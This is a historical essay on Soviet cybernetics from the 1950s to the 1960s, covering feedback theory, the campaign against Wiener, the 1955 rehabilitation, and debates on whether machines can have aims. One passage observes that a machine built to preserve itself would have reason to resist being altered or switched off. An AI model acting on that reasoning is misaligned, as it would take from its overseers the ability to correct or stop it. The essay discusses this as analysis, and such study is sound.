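# How Soviet and post-Soviet cybernetics understood machine control and its risks

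## Cybernetics, the Soviet setting and what "control" meant

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field and published its founding book in 1948. Soviet cybernetics is the version that scientists, engineers, philosophers and planners in the Soviet Union developed from the mid-1950s, after the Soviet press had denounced the subject for several years as a weapon of capitalism. They applied it to almost every science, and for a time the Communist Party expected it to help run a planned economy. They also argued at length about what goals a controlling machine can have and how much authority people should give it. Most of that argument took place before an English-language field of AI safety existed.

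### Feedback

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener explained it with a house thermostat. Someone sets a desired temperature. If the house is colder, the thermostat opens the damper or sends more oil to the furnace, and if the house is warmer, it cuts the supply back. The thermostat acts only on the difference between the reading and the setting, so it doesn't need a model of the weather or the building.

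Wiener expressed the general case algebraically. *X* is the setting, and *A* stands for the machinery that turns an instruction into an output. A sensor returns some multiple *λ* of the output, and the controller subtracts this from the setting and passes the difference, *Y* = *X* − *λAY*, to the machinery. Solving for the output gives *AY* = *XA*/(1 + *λA*). When *λA* is large, the output is close to *X*/*λ* whatever *A* is, which is why a ship's steering engine with feedback can hold the rudder in place almost regardless of the load on it.

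The same expression also shows how feedback fails, because it grows without limit as *A* approaches −1/*λ*. Late readings can cause this, since a correction that suited an earlier state may push the wrong way by the time it takes effect. For a machine that only delays its input, Wiener found that the feedback multiple has to stay below 1, which means that corrections based on old readings have to be small. A badly designed thermostat sends the temperature of a house into violent swings, and Wiener compared these with purpose tremor, in which a patient with an injured cerebellum reaches for a cigarette and swings past it, first one way and then the other.

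During the Second World War Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on apparatus to predict the path of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and they came to suspect that voluntary human movement also relies on feedback. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness looked like a feedback system in runaway oscillation, and he immediately named purpose tremor. In 1943 the three published a paper on purpose and behaviour. *The Birth of Cybernetics*, an essay from the Santa Fe Institute's press, traces the field's founding idea to that paper, which applied a single analysis of purposeful behaviour to self-correcting machines, animals and people. By the end of the decade, according to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), cyberneticians were describing machines, organisms and whole societies as control systems that pursue goals by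 acting on their surroundings and receiving signals about the results. In this vocabulary a thermostat has a goal because it works to reduce the difference between the actual and set temperatures, though the vocabulary leaves open whether it has a goal in the way a person does.

Wiener also distinguished feedback chains that include a person from those that do not. A railway signalman moves levers, and an indicator in the signal tower shows whether the switches and signals have actually moved, in case ice or snow has jammed them. The signalman is part of the chain, but interlocks limit his freedom by blocking some of the more disastrous combinations. A thermostat runs with nobody in the chain, although somebody chose its setting.

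In present-day work on AI, alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers, users or society intend, and loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A thermostat mounted above a radiator is a harmless example of poor alignment, because it keeps the air around it at the chosen temperature while the rest of the house stays cold.

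### *Upravlenie*

Wiener formed "cybernetics" from the Greek word for a steersman, and he pointed out that "governor" descends from the same word through Latin. He meant the spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed. The political meaning of "control" is much more obvious in Russian. The Russian version of his subtitle translates the word as *upravlenie*, which covers steering a machine, managing a factory and governing a country. OpenRussian's *управле́ние*, an online dictionary entry, includes examples about a police department, an island once under French rule and a computer's memory management. Russian also has *kontrol'*, but it mostly means checking and inspection.

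English translators have had to use several words for *upravlenie*. They tend to write "control" in texts about computers and "management" or "governance" in texts about politics and the economy, so a single topic in Russian looks like several in English. To a Russian reader, a Soviet article on machine *upravlenie* would also appear to be about administration.

The systems-analysis.ru reference entry *Management* defines *upravlenie* broadly. One of its definitions makes it a function of organised systems, whether biological, social or technical, that preserves their structure and realises their programme and goals. Another describes a managing subject who organises the activity of a managed object in order to reach stated goals. The first definition allows a system simply to have goals, while the second includes a subject and implies that the goals have a source. That subject is easy to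 name for a thermostat, but harder for a ministry whose computer drafts the plan.

Soviet officials had their own reasons to like the broad sense of "control". Rindzevičiūtė (2019), in *The Unlikely Revolutionaries*, translates *nauchnoe upravlenie* as "scientific governance". The idea was older than cybernetics. It appeared early in the twentieth century, and the revolutionaries took it up. Stalin suppressed it in the 1930s and 1940s, but it returned in the mid-1950s, as cybernetics did. According to Baltic Worlds, economists then described all of Soviet planning as one giant feedback system and proposed a single automated system to control the national economy. The best-known design was OGAS, a nationwide network designed by the Ukrainian computer scientist Viktor Glushkov.

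The scope of Soviet cybernetics widened quickly in the same direction. The article that first presented it favourably in the Soviet scientific press came out in 1955, over the names of Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov; Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, introduces an English translation and treats Kitov as the main author. Peters (2008), in *Betrothal and Betrayal*, gives their definition, which has three parts:

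- the theory of information, above all the statistical theory of how messages are processed and sent;
- the theory of electronic calculating machines, as a theory of "self-organizing logical processes" that resemble human thought;
- the theory of automatic control systems, chiefly feedback, including the nervous system and sense organs considered "from a functional perspective".

The definition does not mention society. The omission looks deliberate, since Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, describes the three authors as trying to keep the theory's social implications quiet. In 1958 the same three published four other definitions then in circulation, including one they credited to Wiener that covered control in machines, living organisms and human society. A conference of about a thousand specialists in Moscow in June 1962 settled on "the purposeful control of complex dynamic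 systems", which could apply to a missile or a government ministry. The information theorist Igor Poletaev complained in 1964 that the specific subject matter was disappearing. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky used the word for a mix-up, which he called "a complete cybernetics", after he once put a letter in the wrong envelope.

The computer pioneer Boris Malinovsky, whom Peters quotes, attributed the early Soviet resentment of cybernetics to its claim to validate control in society by mathematics, automatic control and statistics rather than by Marxism-Leninism. His explanation, given in retrospect, covers only part of the hostility, much of which was plain anti-Americanism. But the Party claimed to direct society on scientific principles, so a rival science of *upravlenie* was a political matter even when its examples were thermostats and guns. Malinovsky's explanation captures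 this point, which an English reader could miss.

### Levels of matter

Soviet authors also had to reconcile their views with dialectical materialism, the official philosophy. It held that everything, including mind, is matter in motion, and that matter has levels. In the nineteenth century, Friedrich Engels had ordered these levels from mechanical movement through physical and chemical processes to life, and Soviet textbooks placed society and human thought at the top. Each level arises from the one below and depends on it, but has its own laws. Living cells obey the laws of chemistry, for example, but on this view chemistry alone could never explain why an animal hunts. A new level arises when changes in quantity add up to a change in quality, as when steadily heated water turns to steam at a certain point.

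Under the doctrine, mechanism was the error of explaining a higher level entirely by the laws of a lower one, and idealism was the error of treating mind or ideas as independent of matter. Cybernetics seemed open to both charges. Its claim that brains and computers were systems of the same kind, usually called the man–machine analogy, looked like mechanism. Wiener's statement that "information is information, not matter or energy" looked like idealism to a suspicious reader. In 1953 a critic who signed himself "Materialist" made both charges, writing that cybernetics extended the principles of computing machines to nature and society "without due regard for their qualitative peculiarities", and that its mechanism was turning into idealism. Peters notes that the 1955 article quoted Wiener's sentence with approval, together with his warning that a materialism which could not accept it would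 not survive, and so presented him as an ally of Soviet philosophy.

The language of these exchanges is dated, but the underlying objection is reasonable. Two systems can fit the same description in terms of signals and corrections and still differ in every other way that matters.

The doctrine's implications for thinking machines were less clear than either side suggested. It denied the existence of an immaterial soul, so it gave no obvious reason why only living tissue could think. But it also ranked thought far above mechanical processes, and a computer, however fast, was an arrangement of switches. A Soviet author could argue from either premise. Kirtchik (2023), in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, warns against treating Soviet Marxism-Leninism as fully coherent or fixed in time, and finds that enthusiasts of cybernetics, as well as orthodox philosophers, doubted the man–machine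 analogy. Many of these doubters argued that the decisive difference lay in society and not in the brain, because human thought is the product of the collective activity of countless generations, which no machine has lived through. This argument is compatible with the official philosophy but does not depend on it.

### The periods of Soviet cybernetics

The Soviet press attacked Wiener from 1950, and in 1954, a year after Stalin's death, a standard philosophical dictionary still called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience. Cybernetics began to regain acceptance in 1955, when the journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy) printed the article by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov alongside a second defence by the philosopher Ernest Kolman. A national Council for Cybernetics followed in 1959. In October 1961 the Party adopted a new programme that named cybernetics among the sciences that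 were to build communism, with uses in industry, transport, planning, accounting and management. Peters judges that by the 1970s little held the field together except its name and a shared interest in computer modelling. In the 1980s "informatics" replaced the name. Meanwhile, a separate research programme on artificial intelligence had grown up inside the Academy of Sciences. According to Kirtchik, the Academy established a council for it in 1987. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

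Historians date these periods slightly differently. Slava Gerovitch, who wrote the standard history in English, dates the rejection from 1948, before the press attacks, and the period of reform from 1955 to 1964. Historians disagree more about what the reform achieved. Gerovitch (2002), in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, describes a movement for radical reform that had become a shallow fashion by the end of the 1960s. Rindzevičiūtė accepts that there were never enough computers and that managers resisted them, but she objects to calling the result a failure. From the mid-1970s, she argues, thinking about government in the Soviet Union meant using the cybernetic language of self-regulation and feedback. The two judgements are compatible if Gerovitch's concerns reform and Rindzevičiūtė's concerns vocabulary. Historians also dispute the early rejection. Krushanov, in *Towards the history of cybernetics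 in the USSR*, proposes revising the common view that Soviet philosophers persecuted cybernetics.

### Four questions

Few Soviet writers set out their views on machine control as a single theory, and they often disagreed. Four questions help compare their positions with one another and with later Western work on AI safety. The first is whether a machine can have aims in a fuller sense than a thermostat does when it works to close a gap. The second is who sets those aims: the engineer, the planner, the Party, or perhaps nobody in particular. The third is what can go wrong, whether through a bad setting, a late or false reading, or people trusting a machine with work it cannot do. The fourth is who stays in command, which depends on whether a person remains in the chain, as the signalman does, and can still change the setting or switch the machine off.

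## Cybernetics condemned as a weapon of capitalism, 1950–1955

The first Soviet authors to write about cybernetics were hostile to it, and they cared more about who would own the new machines than about what the machines could do. Boris Agapov, science editor of the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta* (Literary Gazette), began the attacks in May 1950 with an article on American enthusiasm for "thinking machines". He had seen a January cover of *Time* magazine that showed a Harvard computer, the Mark III, in military uniform. He wrote that the picture made clear whom the machine served. Harvard had indeed built the Mark III for the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, according to *Time*'s cover story.

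### The critics' case

Agapov's article described a "sweet dream" of American capitalists, in which obedient robots replaced class-conscious workers and soldiers who might refuse to fight for the bourgeoisie. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), Gerovitch treats the article as the start of a campaign. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii followed with two attacks, one in the 1951 collection *Against the Philosophizing Henchmen of American and English Imperialism*. In his view, Wiener treated thinking as no more than rearranging symbols by fixed rules, whatever the symbols stand for.

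"Materialist", the pseudonymous critic of 1953, connected this complaint to Agapov's worry about workers and soldiers. If thinking is only signalling, a worker contributes nothing that a machine could not. He accused cyberneticians of applying this description selectively, granting creativity to a "thinking administration" while treating workers of average ability as mechanisms. He then imagined the factory that capitalists wanted, run by a giant electronic brain, with no strikes or uprisings.

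The *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* summarized the case against cybernetics in a short entry in 1954. Its anonymous author wrote that cybernetics showed the inhumanity of the bourgeois worldview, which sought to turn workers into extensions of the machine and instruments of war. In the English version Peters gives, the entry also attributes to cybernetics an imperialist utopia of "replacing living, thinking man, fighting for his interests, by a machine".

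None of these critics feared that a machine would develop aims of its own. "Materialist" wrote that people design a computer down to its smallest screw and that it can act only on the settings they give it. He also rejected the idea that technology drives history. In his view, Western sociologists who blamed machines for war and unemployment, or called the atomic bomb a "world dictator", were relieving capitalists of responsibility.

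### The danger of obedience

Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, sorts the accusations into charges that cybernetics was mechanistic, idealistic, reactionary and imperialistic. The first two concern whether cybernetics was true, while the last two are claims about risk. Critics called it reactionary because it would replace workers who could organise, and imperialistic because it would help build automatic weapons.

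In both cases the danger comes from a machine that does exactly what its owner wants. Workers can limit an employer's power by striking, and soldiers can limit a government's power by refusing orders. Replacing them with machines would remove those limits, even if the machines could not think and had no purposes. This is a serious argument about power, despite the critics' abusive language.

But they did not treat it as a forecast. "Materialist" wrote that robots, fortunately, did not threaten to replace humanity. He asked who would buy the output of automatic factories if nobody paid the workers, and argued that capitalism could not abolish the working class without abolishing itself. That may be a good answer to the idea that machines could replace all workers, but an employer can break a strike by replacing far fewer.

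"Materialist" took the military danger more seriously. He copied a list of customers from an article by the American computing writer Edmund Berkeley: Harvard's laboratory worked for the navy, Pennsylvania's for the army, and a ballistics laboratory had bought machines from Bell. Berkeley had also written that robots were unlikely to be dangerous in themselves but would become so if people hostile to society gained control of them. Berkeley therefore wanted the Defense Department to supervise all American work in the field. "Materialist", who assumed that by hostile people Berkeley meant communists, agreed that the danger lay with whoever controlled the machines but feared different people.

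Wiener had made much the same prediction about labour as his critics. He wrote that the computer revolution was "bound to devalue the human brain", as the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, and that a person of average ability would have nothing left to sell. "Materialist" quoted this passage as the future that cybernetics would bring workers. He left out Wiener's answer, a society based on values other than buying and selling. Iaroshevskii went further and claimed that "semanticists-cannibals" had concluded from Wiener's idea that most of humanity must be exterminated.

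A second warning in Wiener's book had no counterpart in the Soviet attacks. He feared that the new science would add to the concentration of power, which he thought always ended up with the most unscrupulous. Some hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh this effect, but Wiener in 1947 called this "a very slight hope". He did not limit the danger to capitalists. He had also refused to take part in military research after Hiroshima, which the critics either ignored or did not know.

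### A campaign that fed on itself

Gerovitch's evidence that the critics had hardly read Wiener is strongest for the earliest critics. He infers from Agapov's article that Agapov took everything he wrote about cybernetics from *Time*, possibly mostly from the cover. Soviet libraries then withdrew Wiener's book, and Iaroshevskii drew largely on Agapov. Later critics repeated the accusations and added new ones, citing a handful of Wiener's sentences out of context as proof. "Materialist" fits this account less well. He quoted Wiener on social science, conditioned reflexes and the coming industrial revolution, so he had either the book or long extracts from it. His omission of Wiener's answer is therefore harder to explain by ignorance.

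It is unclear who directed the campaign, if anyone did. Peters finds no direct evidence that Stalin was involved, and he cites the information theorist Ilia Novik's recollection that philosophers attacked cybernetics with some "indifference and even fatigue". Krushanov doubts that there was an organised persecution. He argues that nobody was in a position to order one after Stalin's death in March 1953, and that the "Materialist" article was probably the idea of a new journal editor who needed to make a mark. This argument helps explain why the later attacks had so little effect, but it does not apply to those of 1950 to 1952, when Stalin was alive.

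Krushanov also repeats a story that Ekaterina Shkabara wrote the 1954 dictionary entry. Shkabara had helped build the MESM, the first Soviet stored-program computer, under Sergei Lebedev. The story comes from an anonymous source, so it is weak evidence, but it is not absurd. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, Shkabara and other leading scientists published denunciations of Wiener while praising their own research, which used cybernetic ideas.

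The Soviet government wanted its scientists to "overtake and surpass" the West and also to "criticize and destroy" Western scholarship. In January 1950, four months before Agapov's article, it secretly ordered two large electronic computers for military calculation. Engineers built seven copies of one of them, the Strela, and the military used these machines in designing the hydrogen bomb and missile defences. People who worked on such machines learned to avoid suspicious words. They wrote "storage" for computer memory and "data" for information, and they called information theory "the statistical theory of electrical signal transmission with noise". Even the phrase "logical operations" was risky, because it might imply that a machine could think.

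Gerovitch argues that the attacks on cybernetics helped to protect computers. Specialists stopped comparing machines to people, let the ideologists condemn the comparison, and kept calculation as a purely technical subject. The critics accepted this division. "Materialist" praised computers for designing bridges and tall buildings and said they made no errors at all. He explained how capitalists would misuse computers but apparently did not consider how a computer could go wrong. The division also limited scientific research, because it ruled out using computers to model living things or societies.

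### The defence of 1955

The people who rehabilitated cybernetics came from this military world. Anatoly Kitov, an army computer specialist, found Wiener's book in the secret library of a design bureau, decided that cybernetics was serious science and drafted an article about it. His former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, helped to revise the draft. They recruited Sergei Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the nuclear weapons programme, whose name gave the article authority. According to Peters, Kitov and Lyapunov approached *Voprosy filosofii* in 1952, and the editors agreed to publish if the Party consented. Party officials told them that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but not all at once, and suggested giving public talks first. They lectured through 1953 and 1954, while the same journal published the article signed "Materialist".

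The article appeared in August 1955. Gerovitch summarises it as arguing that cybernetics worked and so must be ideologically correct. That is a little unfair, because the article, which Flores published in English, also argued that modelling the nervous system with electronic devices was "profoundly materialistic" and that progress in this work could only strengthen materialism. It accused Soviet philosophers of rejecting cybernetics without studying it. It also put part of the blame on reactionaries abroad, suggesting that they might have promoted idealistic readings of cybernetics to mislead Soviet scientists.

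Their view of the computer stayed close to that of "Materialist". They held that a computer was a tool for thinking, as a shovel was a tool for digging, and that it would not replace the brain, just as the excavator had not replaced hands. Its apparent ability to think came from the program a person had entered. This is the tool view, which holds that a computer only carries out human purposes and has none of its own.

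Yet in their technical pages they describe a less passive device. A computer could judge its own intermediate results and "work out for itself a program of further work" from a few general principles. Used as a controller, it could forecast the effects of several courses of action, choose the best by a set criterion, such as the shortest time, and adjust its own settings as it worked. They saw no conflict here, presumably because people still supplied the principles and the criterion. They did not discuss what would happen if people chose the criterion badly.

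The journal printed a companion article by Ernest Kolman, a Party philosopher who had long denounced mathematicians and would later dispute with Andrei Kolmogorov over thinking machines. Some critics had treated cybernetics as a hoax to discredit the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose theory of conditioned reflexes was the approved Soviet account of the brain. In *Co je to kybernetika*, a slightly shortened Czech translation of the article, Kolman (1956) opens by replying that the West would hardly build institutes and hold congresses for that purpose when it had cheaper propaganda.

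Kolman's main argument was about analogy. Sound, light and electric current are different things, but one theory of oscillation covers them all because their quantities change in the same way. He thought cybernetics did the same for control, and that the comparison was safe as long as nobody assumed that things with the same form had the same nature. He applied this to a British electronic toy, a metal mouse that took 120 seconds to find its bait in a maze of 25 cells on the first run and 15 seconds on the second. He thought it ridiculous to say that the mouse had a memory or had acquired a conditioned reflex, but reasonable to say that lasting electrical connections had formed. Two pages later he admitted that there was no better word than "memory" for the part of a computer that stores results.

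Kolman also argued that machines could never fully replace mathematicians. He based this on Soviet mathematicians' proofs that, for some classes of problem, no single algorithm, or fixed procedure, solves every case. The proofs do not support his conclusion, because they do not show that a human mathematician could solve every case.

### Wiener in Soviet translation

The two articles turned Wiener from an enemy into a founder and changed his ideas. Peters describes the result as a translation in the broad sense, an adaptation to Soviet intellectual and military institutions. Wiener's "feedback mechanism" became "the theory of feedback", because theory carried more weight in Soviet science than American pragmatism did. The articles also replaced his usual example, the servomechanism (a device that corrects its own position, such as a ship's steering engine), with the computer. This centred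 the subject on a general-purpose machine that could in principle regulate anything.

The articles were selective about Wiener's politics. They restored the passage that "Materialist" had cut, and correctly reported that Wiener expected automation to do harm where everything was for sale and wanted a different kind of society. They expressed regret only that he did not recognise the need for revolution. Kolman added that Wiener's second book contained sharp criticism of American monopolies. But neither article mentioned his pacifism or his fear of concentrated power, a fear that readers could easily have applied to the Soviet government.

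By 1959 Soviet readers could buy *Cybernetics* in Russian, and in June 1960 Wiener visited the Soviet Union. Peters compares his reception to a prophet's return home, and Gerovitch reproduces a photograph of him in Moscow with Lyapunov and the biophysicist Gleb Frank. Ten years earlier, Agapov had introduced him to Soviet readers as an old, fleshy man who smoked cigars. Wiener also published a warning in 1960 about machines that pursue badly chosen purposes, a danger that neither "Materialist" nor the 1955 writers had raised.

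### Machines and the social order

Soviet defenders of cybernetics shared its critics' belief that capitalism and socialism used technology for different ends. "Materialist", a critic, had written that the development of technology depends on the economic system, and that capitalism used computers for war while socialism used them for construction. Kolman, defending cybernetics, wrote that capitalists used it to frighten educated employees with unemployment and so keep them obedient, and that the situation in the Soviet Union was exactly the opposite. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov wrote that automation in a socialist society made labour easier and more productive. The defenders used this hostile view of capitalism to justify adopting Wiener's science, although it had earlier been used to justify banning his book.

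The belief is partly sound, since the same machine can free a worker from drudgery or take away his wage, depending on who owns it and what happens to the savings. But the two 1955 articles treated it as settling a question that could have been investigated. Neither article discussed how a Soviet manager or ministry might misuse a computer, or whether a state that employed everyone might also welcome workers who could not strike. Kolman came closest when he criticized the psychological tests that Soviet psychologists had used in the 1930s, but he blamed the harm on an unscientific use of numbers.

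## The dispute over whether machines could have aims of their own

The 1955 defenders of cybernetics had assumed that people would always give a computer its principles and its criterion for choosing between courses of action. Within a few years Soviet authors were arguing over whether this had to be so. M. N. Andryushchenko thought it did, and wrote in a 1959 article in *Filosofskie nauki* (Philosophical Sciences) that a machine "has no aim, no needs, and no criteria". Three readers objected, and in 1960 the journal printed their objection with her reply.

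### A machine that writes its own instructions

In *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, the English version of the exchange, Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1961) started with the two official charges against the idea of thinking machines, idealism and mechanism. They rejected the charge of idealism because a machine is a material object. They also rejected the charge of mechanism. If growing complexity had turned inorganic matter into life, they asked, why could it not do something similar for a machine? They expected the objection that consciousness on Earth has only ever arisen from life, and called it geocentric, a way of thinking Engels had mocked.

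They borrowed their definition of an aim from a Soviet book on philosophical categories, which said that a person has an aim if he pictures the result before he acts. They also quoted Lenin, who had written that the objective world produces human aims, although people imagine that their aims come from outside it. They did not explain the quotation, but it helps their case, because if human aims also have outside causes, an outside cause cannot by itself rule out a machine having aims of its own.

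They conceded that the machines of 1960 followed more or less rigid programs. The machine they had in mind did not exist yet, and would work like this:

1. People write a general algorithm and build some general criteria into it.
2. The machine collects information about its surroundings through artificial sense organs, and also draws on human knowledge written in a formal language.
3. From this material it constructs several versions of a second algorithm, which will direct its own actions.
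4. It picks the best version by the general criteria.
5. It acts on that version.

They described the fourth step as setting a goal and the fifth as realising it. Their example of a criterion was the machine's preservation of its own structure. The published English version has "storage" instead of "preservation", but the Russian word was probably *sokhranenie*, which can mean either. "Preservation" fits Andryushchenko's reply much better.

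In this design people write the criteria and the machine writes the goals, so a defender of the tool view could still say that the aims are human. That argument is fair when the criterion is narrow, such as finishing a calculation in the shortest time, but less convincing when the criterion is self-preservation, because the people who chose it would have decided very little about what the machine will do. Neither side mentioned that a machine built to preserve itself would also have a reason to stop anyone from altering it or switching it off.

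Andryushchenko accepted that a machine might acquire a property analogous to consciousness, but she accused her opponents of inferring from this that it could actually think. Her main argument was about need. An animal goes round an obstacle because collisions hurt, whereas a toy does so because an engineer taught it to, and the engineer could equally well have made it hit the obstacle over and over.

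She traced the difference to metabolism. A living thing has to exchange matter with its surroundings, and it begins to disintegrate if the exchange stops even briefly. A machine has no such need. She took her example from a popular book by L. Teplov, who imagined devices that moved into the sun to charge their batteries and into the shade when the batteries were full. The devices seemed to look after themselves, but if somebody shut one away, it would keep its structure indefinitely and start up again once charged. She pointed out that computers are safest when nobody is using them. She therefore placed even the simplest organism far above the Perceptron, an American machine that learned to recognise patterns, since an organism's reactions improve because of its own needs rather than for somebody else's goal, as the Perceptron's did.

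*Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis, 1968), a collection of essays on the controversy, included a version of this argument by the biologist K. Trincher. He wrote that a machine wears out with use and lasts longer if left idle, while an organism dies if it stops working. He was wrong to claim that metabolism contradicts the second law of thermodynamics, because organisms take in energy and give off heat.

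The toy illustrates well that nothing is at stake for the machine, but needs and aims are different. People pursue many aims that do nothing to keep them alive, and a machine built to preserve itself would try to do so even if it would not fall apart when left alone.

Another of Andryushchenko's illustrations weakens her argument. She quoted Marx's remark that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he builds the cell in his head before he builds it in wax. Bees build in hexagons, which mathematicians later found to be the shape that needs the least wax, but people don't conclude from this that bees think. The machine her opponents described, however, would construct several plans and compare them before acting, so it would be more like the architect than the bee.

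### Kolmogorov's lecture

Andrei Kolmogorov, the mathematician who gave probability theory its modern foundations, took up the subject in a lecture, "Automata and Life", at Moscow State University on 6 April 1961. He meant it for the staff and graduate students of his faculty, but it became a public event. A popular magazine, *Tekhnika – molodezhi* (Technology for Youth), planned to print a summary by his colleague N. G. Rychkova. The plan evidently caused concern, because Aksel Berg, the admiral who chaired the Academy's Council for Cybernetics, sent Kolmogorov a query.

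In his reply to Berg, Kolmogorov set out five theses and said he feared they would cause a great deal of argument. He added that the magazine would listen if the president of the Academy found the summary inadmissible. The summary appeared that autumn. Kolmogorov also told Aleksei Lyapunov, one of the 1955 defenders of cybernetics, that he now doubted he should have sent Berg the cautious thesis, which said that the real achievements of cybernetics were more modest than popular books made out.

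Kolmogorov's boldest thesis was that anyone who defines thinking purely by function must accept that people could, in principle, create thinking beings. Under such a definition, a material system thinks if one can sensibly discuss problems of science or literature with it. He favoured functional definitions partly because of space travel. Engels had defined life as the way in which protein bodies exist, which would not help anyone who met living things made of something else.

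Tondl's Czech survey of the dispute, *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* (1963), found a weakness in Alan Turing's imitation game, a similar test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. Tondl argued that a machine does not necessarily think just because it convinces somebody that it does. Kolmogorov could have answered that he was proposing a definition, not a way of gathering evidence, but his critics would then have been free to reject the definition.

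Kolmogorov thought the common definition of cybernetics, as the study of systems with aims fixed in advance, was too narrow. He wanted cybernetics also to explain how ordinary cause and effect produce systems that appear to act for a purpose. He suggested that there must be intermediate cases, such as a crystal, which grows from a seed but has no organs. He also discussed heredity, which serves to reproduce a given form and to let that form vary and improve. He asked who had set this purpose, if not the system itself, implying that a system can have aims that nobody gave it. He added that anyone who imitated life with automata would have to allow for aims that change during evolution.

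Kolmogorov also answered people who thought the human mind was too rich for any machine to match. Some of them pointed to problems that no algorithm can solve, as Ernest Kolman had in 1955, and Kolmogorov replied that by this standard people cannot think either. Tondl answered the related claim that the brain has infinitely many properties by pointing out that every material object does, in the same sense.

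Kolmogorov held that a human being is a material system of finite complexity, but he knew that finite numbers can be unmanageably large. If a lamp is controlled by *n* switches, each with two positions, the switches have 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. A rule for lighting the lamp specifies whether it is on or off for each combination, so there are 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible rules. Three switches allow 256 rules, which a person can write out, but five allow 4,294,967,296.

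He therefore sorted numbers by what one can do with them in practice:

| | What one can do | For a person | For a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Go through every way of connecting that many elements | 3 | 10 |
| Medium | Go through the elements, but not every way of connecting them | 1,000 | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Large | Devise a system for naming the elements, but not go through them | 10<sup>100</sup> | 10 to the power 10<sup>10</sup> |

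Kolmogorov held that no machine, however advanced, would solve a problem that required going through a large number of cases. He concluded that the study of life has to deal with very large numbers but does not require the concept of infinity.

His arithmetic also implies, though he did not draw this conclusion, that people can build every part of a machine without having chosen everything it does. A device with a thousand two-position inputs can meet 2<sup>1000</sup> different situations, about 10<sup>301</sup>, so its designer cannot check what it will do in each of them.

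Viktor Glushkov, the designer of OGAS, came closer to saying this at the large Moscow conference on cybernetics in the summer of 1962. Semkov (1962) reports in *The Philosophical Questions of Cybernetics* that Glushkov told the delegates that even simple programs with conditional steps could establish facts independently of their programmers. He said that a machine cleverer than its creator had become a practical problem in planning the national economy and was no longer a topic for discussion. He also thought that a computer given the laws of heredity, mutation and natural selection could in theory run through the whole of evolution, up to any level of consciousness. His computing centre in Kyiv had tried this on a small scale.

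Glushkov ended by predicting that automatic helpers would surpass human consciousness and that the human role would become even more important. Semkov records no argument for the claim about the human role. At the same conference, Kolmogorov said that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being should itself count as a thinking being. According to Semkov's summary, the discussion showed that there was not yet enough basis for a clear answer.

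### What the designer puts in

Kolman, by then a member of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, wrote the most direct reply to Kolmogorov, which Berg and colleagues printed right after the lecture. He argued that machines able to copy or improve themselves would have these abilities only because a designer had thought of them, and that a machine that writes its own program or forms a scientific hypothesis does so because somebody programmed it to. He also quoted the end of an encyclopaedia article on cybernetics, in which Kolmogorov himself had written that machines only carry out auxiliary operations for purposes that people set. Finally, he objected to stretching definitions until they included machines, which he compared to saying that dogs and chairs are the same because both have four legs.

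Kolman was right about where the abilities come from, but a designer who gives a machine the ability to change has not chosen what it will change into. In Glushkov's simulated evolution, the programmer specifies the rules of inheritance and selection but not what the resulting creatures will seek. Kolman did not consider such a case. He held that automata, however advanced, would remain part of technology, which society places between itself and nature.

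He conceded more than his tone suggests, because he did not dispute that science might one day describe feelings and will formally and that machines could then reproduce them. He asked only that people call this a hypothesis. He also thought that devices made of living cells would differ fundamentally from computers. The editors' foreword, which Kolman signed with Berg and V. D. Pekelis, goes further and says that if science ever grew artificial organisms with a mental life, there would be hardly any reason to call them machines. Under that rule, no machine could ever have aims of its own, because anything that had them would no longer count as a machine. Kolmogorov had complained in his lecture about people who avoided interesting questions by narrowing the meaning of their terms.

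Berg himself had been blunter in 1962, writing that machines "do not think and never will" and that only the living nerve cells of the human brain can think. The 1968 foreword states only that nobody could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible.

I. I. Artobolevsky and A. E. Kobrinsky, two specialists in machinery, objected on practical grounds that an engineer cannot build a thinking machine until somebody explains what thinking consists of, and they did not believe that Kolmogorov could. They quoted his description of a mathematician at work, in which a desire to investigate some problem "apparently" arises first, then a rough idea of the answer comes from an unknown source, and only after that does formal reasoning begin. They thought that words like "apparently" left everything that mattered unexplained.

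The objection is especially strong for aims, because Kolmogorov's description begins with a desire and he had no explanation of how a machine would acquire one. He more or less admitted this when he mocked a program that composed tunes by finding four matching notes in a stock of about seventy songs and copying the note that came next. He wrote that such programs imitated only externals as long as nobody could say how beings that want music differ from beings that do not.

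### The stadium

The best-known argument for the tool view came from a short story by Anatoly Dneprov, the pen name of Anatoly Mickevich, a physicist who had served in military intelligence. In *The Game*, Dneprov (1961) imagined a congress of 1,400 young mathematicians who agree to spend a Sunday in Moscow's Lenin Stadium passing binary numbers to one another according to fixed rules. The narrator's rule is to pass only the first four digits of any number he receives to the girl in front of him, who gets bored and leaves after about three hours.

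The next day the organiser, Professor Zarubin, explains that the delegates have been acting as a Soviet computer, the Ural. The Georgians served as its memory, the Ukrainians held the rules of grammar and the Russians held the dictionary. Together they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, although none of them knows Portuguese. One word came out as nonsense because one girl had left. Zarubin concludes that even a perfect imitation of thinking is not thinking.

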